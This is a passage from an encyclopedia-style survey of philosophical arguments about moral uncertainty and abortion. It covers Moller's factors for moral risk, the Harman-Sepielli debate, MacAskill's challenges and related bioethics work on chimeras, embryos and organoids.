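Because Frank relies on other people's judgement, Moller adds a case in which the agent thinks the question through for herself. Because of a temporary condition, any child Sally conceived now would be severely disabled, though the child's life would still be worth living. If she waits a month, she will have a healthy child. She reasons that conceiving now would harm no one, because the disabled child would otherwise never have existed. She knows that some moral theories imply it would still be deeply wrong, but she thinks they are slightly more likely to be mistaken than correct. She conceives now because it is a little more convenient.

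Moller thinks that one can criticise Sally from her own point of view, because she accepts that there is a substantial chance of serious wrongdoing and could avoid it by giving up almost nothing. He uses her point of view because a reader may simply think that her act is wrong, which would prove nothing about risk.

He adds that people sometimes regret the values they once acted on. A man who thinks that only pleasure matters might have an affair and later see the importance of loyalty. His regret suggests that he took a moral risk, even if he did not notice it at the time.

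Moller also rejects the opposite extreme, that one must never take a moral risk. Such a rule would require people to ruin their lives to avoid a tiny chance of a trivial wrong. It would also leave no permissible option when both acting and not acting might be wrong.

### Moller's five factors

Between these extremes, Moller lists five things that a person should consider before taking a moral risk:

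1. how likely it is that the act is wrong;
2. how wrong it would be;
3. what it would cost her not to do it;
4. how far she is responsible for facing the choice;
5. whether not doing it would also involve a moral risk.

Lockhart's rule leaves out the burden on the agent. Responsibility for facing the choice matters because someone forced into it by another person can more easily justify refusing a heavy burden. Moller says his list of factors is not exhaustive and gives no formula for combining them, so his account often cannot settle a particular woman's case.

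On the last factor, he thinks abortion differs from most moral controversies. Euthanizing a dying infant is morally risky, but so is letting it suffer horribly. With abortion, he argues, the risks lie overwhelmingly on one side, because hardly anyone thinks women are generally required to abort. He allows exceptions, such as a child whose life would not be worth living or a birth that would cause others in the community to starve. But the case against continuing the pregnancy would have to be very strong to match the possible wrong of killing an innocent person. MacAskill has since argued that philosophers draw such practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simply.

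Early motherhood can ruin a young woman's life, but Moller counts this as a burden on her, not as a moral risk of continuing the pregnancy. A parent who ruined his own life to give his child a small pleasure might be crazy, but he would not be immoral. Moller holds that the burdens on a woman may similarly permit her to abort but cannot require it. Guerrero lists many of these burdens among the things that could morally compel an abortion. The difference matters less to Moller's conclusion than to Guerrero's, because Moller thinks a heavy burden can outweigh the moral risk of abortion without creating a duty to abort.

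Moller concludes that most people who consider an abortion have a moral reason against it, "probably not a weak one", but that other considerations can override it. He applies the argument to men as well. If abortion is harder to justify, they have more reason to avoid causing unintended pregnancies and must make greater sacrifices to do so, such as giving up risky sex. Moller also thinks that moral risk counts against eating meat, and he found that his audiences' receptiveness depended on whether he used abortion or vegetarianism as the main example.

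Moller is much more cautious about the law. A woman who avoids a moral risk bears the burden herself, but a legislator who bans abortion imposes it on many women. If abortion is permissible, imposing that burden would be deeply wrong. Legislators therefore face a serious moral risk whether they allow abortion or forbid it, and Moller's argument about individuals, which relies on the risk being one-sided, may not apply to them. Deane-Peter Baker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, did use moral risk in 2016 to argue that abortion should be illegal.

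### Later arguments about chimeras, embryos and organoids

Later writers in bioethics have applied similar reasoning to other beings whose moral status is in doubt. Koplin and Wilkinson (2019), in *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras*, discuss a possible way of growing human organs for transplant. Scientists would disable the genes a pig embryo needs to grow a certain organ, then inject human stem cells that would form the organ instead. Some human cells might also end up in the animal's brain. We would not know what mental capacities the animal had, or which capacities give a being full moral status.

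To show why even a small chance matters, they imagine a future in which the method sometimes fails and doctors then kill a newborn human baby for the organ. Most people would accept this only if it happened extremely rarely, if at all, so they might demand similar confidence that a chimera does not have a human's moral status.

Koplin and Wilkinson consider two principles. The first forbids a course of action if we can reasonably fear that it will seriously harm beings of full moral status. This principle faces the difficulty Moller found in forbidding all moral risk, since both acting and not acting may raise such a fear. The second, more permissive principle allows the risky course only if no alternative would bring the same benefit without the risk.

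Koplin and Wilkinson argue that anyone who applies either principle to chimeras should also apply it to ordinary pigs. In one experiment, a small pig knew where food was hidden, and a larger pig learned to follow it and take the food. The small pig then began to wait until its rival was far away, out of sight or busy before going to the food. It's unclear how much understanding this involves, but Koplin and Wilkinson think the behaviour is enough to leave pigs' moral status in doubt. Farming chimeras could save lives, whereas people who give up pork can eat something else.

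Koplin and Wilkinson distrust the intuition that pigs obviously have low moral status, citing a study in which students who had just eaten beef jerky were less willing to grant moral consideration to food animals than students who had eaten cashews. They lean towards caution about both chimeras and pigs, but allow that people may worry too much about chimeras and too little about pigs.

Żuradzki (2014), in *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation*, reconstructs the pro-life position on human embryos as an argument from doubt: if an embryo might have full moral status, and the reasons for destroying it would not justify killing an adult, one should treat it as if it had that status. This argument does not depend on whether the embryo is the same being as the later adult. Żuradzki accepts that doubt sometimes gives a reason for caution, but denies that it can justify unconditional protection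 for embryos, such as a ban on embryo research or in vitro fertilisation.

In *Do Not Risk Homicide*, Braddock (2024) reaches a much stricter conclusion about abortion than Guerrero or Moller. He argues that abortions after ten weeks are wrong because there is a substantial chance that the fetus is a person, and they risk an unjust killing without sufficient justification. The pregnant woman in Guerrero's example is at this stage, but he blames her only because she is in doubt and sees no compelling moral reason for the abortion.

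Scientists can now also make embryo-like structures from human stem cells. The Progress Educational Trust comment piece *Are human embryo models embryos* applies a strict form of the precautionary principle. It argues that researchers should not create these models if there is any doubt about their moral status.

In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (2026), the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group favours a more moderate approach to brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells. If an organoid might plausibly be sentient, researchers could avoid using it or, perhaps more reasonably, submit their work to the kind of review required for research on sentient animals. Reviewers would weigh the possible harm to the organoid against the need for the research and its expected benefits. Organoids that show no plausible sign of sentience would be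 exempt from these restrictions.

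## Three points on which the argument turns

Lockhart, Guerrero and Moller all assume that a person's doubts about morality should affect what she does. Some philosophers reject that assumption. Others accept it but disagree about how much a woman's own interests count against a moral risk, or doubt that continuing a pregnancy carries as little moral risk as Lockhart and Moller suppose.

### Whether moral doubt should guide action

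In his review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Weatherson imagines Jane, who is on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital. A fellow passenger on the subway convinces her that morality requires an impersonal concern for the whole world, so she ought to visit the patient most in need of a visitor instead. When she arrives, her new belief is too weak to overcome her wish to see her friend, so she visits the friend, feeling a little guilty.

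Jane has broken PR2, because she did not choose the act she thought most likely to be right. Yet if the passenger was wrong, Weatherson sees nothing to criticise in what she did. It wasn't immoral, since visiting her friend was right and she did it because she cared about her friend. It wasn't imprudent, since she did what she believed would best satisfy her desires. She may have lacked resolve, but that is no objection to the visit. Weatherson therefore asks what kind of "should" PR2 contains. Lockhart calls it a norm of rational action, but Jane seems to break it without acting irrationally.

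One could answer that Jane ought to want to do the right thing, whatever it is, and that if she did, it would have been irrational for her to visit her friend. Weatherson replies that a good person wants to help her friends and avoid harming others, and that Jane would be a worse person if she often acted from a desire to do right as such. The philosopher Michael Smith called that desire a moral fetish.

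Sepielli replied in 2016 that people can follow rules for moral doubt without this motive, that the motive is not bad, and that whether it is bad does not affect whether such a rule is true. As an example of the first point, a woman might continue her pregnancy for the sake of the fetus and use her doubts only to judge how much the fetus may matter.

Weatherson also suggests that PR2's consequences are so striking that they might refute it. If someone is more confident that a diner with slight doubts about eating meat can reasonably order the sirloin than that PR2 is true, they should give up PR2. Lockhart accepted the consequence for abortion, so that example would not move him, but a reader who finds it incredible has a reason to reject his rule. The objection is much weaker against Moller's more moderate view.

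Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues instead from the principle that people are to blame for an act only if, given their state of mind, they should not have done it. For example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. She did what she should have done given her beliefs, so she is not to blame. If moral beliefs worked the same way, someone certain of a false moral view should act on it and would be blameless for doing so.

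Harman thinks this is plainly wrong. In her example, Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. He may have thought about morality as much as most people do and listened to the arguments against his view. But he knows he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks that is enough to make him blameworthy. She extends the argument to Lockhart, Guerrero and Moller, though she allows that they may not accept that their views excuse Max.

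In another of Harman's examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he is 10 per cent sure that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. He remains 90 per cent sure that he ought to teach her, but thinks refusing would not be very seriously wrong. Under PR2, he should still teach her. Under a rule that multiplies credence by stakes, he should refuse if the wrong would be grave enough on the speaker's view. Harman says Sue would be right to resent his refusal, even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

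Harman's alternative, Actualism, holds that what people should do usually depends on their beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral view is actually true. Moral opinions matter only when they are evidence about the non-moral facts. This lets her explain Moller's example of Frank, the dean who chose a plan that four of his ten advisers considered a moral catastrophe. Frank didn't know why they objected, so their alarm was evidence that the plan might do something terrible. But if a woman already knows the facts about her pregnancy, Harman thinks her doubts give her no reason against an abortion that is in fact permissible. Nor does being certain that abortion is permissible excuse her if it is gravely wrong.

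Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, questions the link between blame and what a person should do. There may be several senses of "should", and only some of them may settle whether that person is to blame. He also denies that his own view makes Bob's refusal right. The rule he defends begins "if there is some chance that this is wrong", rather than "if you have some credence that this is wrong", and Sepielli thinks the chance that women should not drive is about zero, whatever Bob believes.

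This protects Sepielli from the example, but it also makes his rule less useful for settling disputes. Lockhart hoped that people who disagreed about abortion could still agree on what a doubtful person should do. Under Sepielli's rule, a woman who is unsure about abortion will count the chance that it is wrong when she decides. But an observer who is certain that abortion is permissible will think there is no such chance, and will see no mistake if she ignores it.

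Sepielli's main argument is that people in doubt need something to act on. Under actualism, what a person should do depends on which moral view is true, and the doubtful person does not know this. She can still make her best try at doing what she has reason to do, but she has to consider how likely the various moral views are. Harman would allow that one sense of "should" depends only on moral beliefs, but she finds it uninteresting. She compares it to asking what Nora should believe about the age of the earth if Nora considers only the word of Tom, who thinks it is 6,000 years old, and ignores the scientists. Sepielli agrees that the question about Nora is pointless, but he thinks a doubtful person cannot avoid asking what her best try would be.

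Sepielli therefore accepts two standards. One depends on the true moral theory and the probabilities of the non-moral facts, and the other depends on the probabilities of the moral theories. An act can be right by one standard and wrong by the other, and Sepielli thinks nothing ranks one above the other. He doesn't expect them to conflict from the agent's own point of view. If she is certain of a moral theory, she follows it, and if she isn't, she can use only the standard that takes her doubt into account.

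Someone unsure which moral theory is true might also be unsure how to respond to that doubt, then unsure how to respond to this further doubt, and so on without end. Sepielli answers that she may still be able to act without settling how to respond, because different methods may lead to the same act. Suppose she finds theory T1 slightly more likely than T2, but more is at stake on T2. She is far more confident that she should weigh the stakes than that she should follow the likelier theory. If she chooses between these two methods by following the likelier one, she will weigh the stakes and so follow T2. If she instead weighs the two methods against each other, she will also follow T2, provided that about as much is at stake on each method.

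The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers in this debate find it implausible to ignore moral beliefs altogether. It also describes an argument by Abelard Podgorski about people for whom learning a fact would change how likely they think a moral theory is. Podgorski argues that views like Harman's can recommend that these people do something certain to be morally worse than another available act. If Podgorski is right, Harman's view has a defect that does not depend on intuitions about blame. But this would not show that Lockhart's rule is the right way to take moral beliefs into account.

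### How a woman's own costs count

Lockhart assumes that only moral norms matter, and Moller objects that this makes his rule unhelpful to most of the women it is meant to advise. A typical woman considering an abortion thinks it is probably not wrong and has strong prudential reasons for it. She can accept that the moral reasons, though weak, favour continuing the pregnancy, and still say that her other reasons are much stronger. Moller concludes that abortion is unlikely to be irrational in any realistic case, at least on the grounds Lockhart gives.

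MacAskill also thinks that a decision should take account of every kind of reason. This undermines a simple form of the argument, in which continuing the pregnancy dominates abortion, meaning that it is better if abortion is wrong and no worse if abortion is permissible. But if there is no moral reason against abortion and a woman has a prudential reason for it, abortion is the better choice overall, so continuing no longer dominates. MacAskill concludes that this form of the argument will almost never apply, either to abortion or to eating meat.

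Once dominance fails, the size of each reason matters. Suppose that continuing a pregnancy would have a badness of 10 for a woman, that abortion would have a badness of 100 if it were wrong, and that her credence that it is wrong is 0.2. The expected badness of abortion is then 20, so she should continue. If abortion would have a badness of only 40 if it were wrong, its expected badness would be 8, and she should have the abortion. Continuing may still be the better choice, but her doubt alone is not enough to show that it is.

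Another problem is that people usually think such costs permit a choice without requiring it. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you stop it with your legs. You may refuse to sacrifice your legs, but you may also make the sacrifice. If you add up moral and prudential reasons and must choose the option with the highest total, you are required either to make the sacrifice or to refuse it, except in the rare case of a tie. Kaczmarek and Lloyd think that MacAskill, among others, misdescribes common-sense morality in this way.

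They distinguish a reason's requiring strength, which is how far it counts towards making an act obligatory, from its justifying strength, which is how far it counts towards making the act permissible. On a view they take from the philosopher Daniel Muñoz, your right to your own body strongly justifies keeping your legs but does not require you to keep them. On Peter Singer's more demanding view, the two strengths are always equal. Each cell in the table gives the requiring strength first and the justifying strength second.

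| Option | Muñoz's view | Singer's view | Expected strength at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 and 10 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 5.25 |
| Rescue the five | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Under their rule, an option is acceptable if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative. Refusing is acceptable because its expected justifying strength is 5.25, while the expected requiring strength of rescuing is 5. Rescuing is also acceptable. With eight people on the track, the requiring strength of rescuing rises to 8, so you have to save them.

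Kaczmarek and Lloyd do not discuss abortion, but their rule would apply. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 in a view that she must continue her pregnancy. On this view, continuing has requiring and justifying strengths of 100, and aborting has 0 for both. She has a credence of 0.8 in a second view, on which her right to her body gives aborting a justifying strength of 60 but no requiring strength, and continuing has 5 for both. The expected requiring strength of continuing is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24, and the expected justifying strength of aborting is 0.8 × 60 = 48. Since 48 is greater than 24, she may do either. If the first view gave continuing a requiring strength of 300, the 24 would become 64, and she would have to continue.

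The rule can also be too permissive. It permits an act that a person has strong reasons against and is 99.9 per cent sure nothing justifies, if the remaining 0.1 per cent is credence in a view that gives the act an enormous justification. Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that the act can be acceptable under their rule and still be far worse than the alternative, and that other rules have implausible results too.

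Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, defend freedom of choice in another way. They point out that one moral view may permit only some of the options that another permits, as when one permits only continuing a pregnancy and the other permits both continuing and aborting it. Rules like PR2 then always favour the stricter view, however unlikely it is. Barry and Tomlin imagine Sue, who has received $30,000 and is 99 per cent sure that she may do as she likes with it. She has a 1 per cent credence in Singer's view that she must give it all away, and even on that view keeping it would be only a minor wrong. PR2 would still require her to give it all away, because doing so is certainly permissible. Barry and Tomlin are not convinced by Lockhart's appeal to family obligations, because many people think such a gift is permissible.

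They argue that requiring an act can conflict with a theory that permits it. In their starkest example, two theories permit suicide because, under both, control over the end of one's own life is valuable. The theories differ on a minor duty, so suicide is the only option certain to be permissible. A rule like PR2 would require it, which would take away the choice that both theories protect.

Barry and Tomlin therefore score whole sets of permitted options. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which A is permissible, B is slightly wrong (−1) and C is very wrong (−20). She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which all three are permissible and having too narrow a choice is a loss. Barry and Tomlin give each set the average score of its options, minus any penalty for being too narrow.

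| Permitted options | Strict theory (0.4) | Permissive theory (0.6) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −10 | −6.0 |
| A or B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B or C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The best set is A or B, so she may do B even though A is the only option certain to be permissible.

This doesn't necessarily make abortion permissible for a woman in doubt. Barry and Tomlin think she may have to continue the pregnancy, even when the loss of choice counts against requiring it, because she has no middle course and the possible wrong is very grave. Suppose abortion scores −100 on a view in which she has a credence of 0.2. Allowing her both options then carries an expected penalty of 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the penalty for requiring her to continue is more than 12.5 on the permissive view, in which she has a credence of 0.8, both options should be open to her. If it is less, she should continue.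 These figures are illustrative, but they show that the two sides would have to settle how bad it is for morality itself to require a woman to carry a pregnancy to term. Barry and Tomlin concede that their method makes theories harder to compare, because it needs a common scale for restrictions as well as for wrong acts.

### Whether the risks fall on one side

Not everyone accepts Moller's claim that the moral risk lies overwhelmingly in having an abortion. In a note to his 2016 reply to Weatherson, Sepielli says there are plausible arguments that carrying a pregnancy to term is morally riskier, and cites earlier work by Harman.

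MacAskill gives the fullest challenge to Lockhart's argument. He considers Isobel, who is deciding whether to have an abortion. If she is uncertain only about the moral status of the fetus, continuing the pregnancy looks like the safe choice. But if she takes moral uncertainty seriously, she should also consider her uncertainty about other moral questions, some of which bear on whether to have a child.

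One such question is whether it is good to create a new person. On the total view in population ethics, a happy life adds value to the world, which gives Isobel a further reason to continue the pregnancy. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its welfare is above a certain level. Creating a child whose life was worth living but fell below that level would make the world worse. Even if Isobel found such a view unlikely, she would still have to give it some weight, just as Lockhart would have her give weight to views on which abortion is wrong.

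The moral risk of continuing a pregnancy may also depend on what else the woman could do with the resources a child would need. MacAskill cites a 2016 estimate by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, that about $3,200 could do as much good in a poor country as saving a life. He argues that there could therefore be a moral reason against even a vegetarian diet, since one that cost an extra $1.53 a week would use up about that much over 40 years. Raising a child costs far more. Moller treated the burdens of continuing a pregnancy as falling on the woman, and not as a moral risk. But if she would otherwise use the money to save lives, part of the burden falls on the people she does not save.

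MacAskill relies on intertheoretic comparison to answer the objection that these lives are too small a consideration to matter, since most people think killing is much worse than letting someone die. One theory might hold that killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, while a consequentialist theory holds that the two are equally bad. If we assume the theories agree about how bad letting someone die is, killing is 1,000 times as bad on the first theory as on the consequentialist one. If we assume instead that they agree about how bad killing is, letting someone die is 1,000 times as bad on the consequentialist theory as on the first.

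Suppose Isobel gives each theory a credence of one half, the fetus counts as a person on both, and continuing the pregnancy would use money she would otherwise use to save ten people. These numbers are not MacAskill's.

| What the theories agree on | Expected badness of aborting | Expected badness of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Letting one person die has a badness of 1 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
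| Killing one person has a badness of 1,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 1,000 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,005 |

In the first row, she should continue the pregnancy, and abortion would be the better choice only if she could save more than 500 people. In the second row, saving two would be enough. Her credences and the facts are the same in both rows. The example assumes that she would give the money away, and a woman who would spend it on herself could not appeal to the people it might have saved.

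Isobel might divide her credence between the two ways of comparing the theories. MacAskill notes that the comparison with the higher stakes would then tend to determine her decision. He finds this plausible up to a point, but if she thought that comparison very unlikely, a tiny credence in enormous stakes would determine what she does. Lockhart's equity principle would avoid having to choose between the comparisons by giving both theories equal stakes, but Sepielli's objections to it would still apply.

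MacAskill argues that moral uncertainty alone does not show that abortion is wrong, because what a woman in doubt should do also depends on her other moral beliefs and on how she compares the theories she finds credible. His argument leaves open whether women in doubt should avoid abortion, and on some credences and some comparisons they should.
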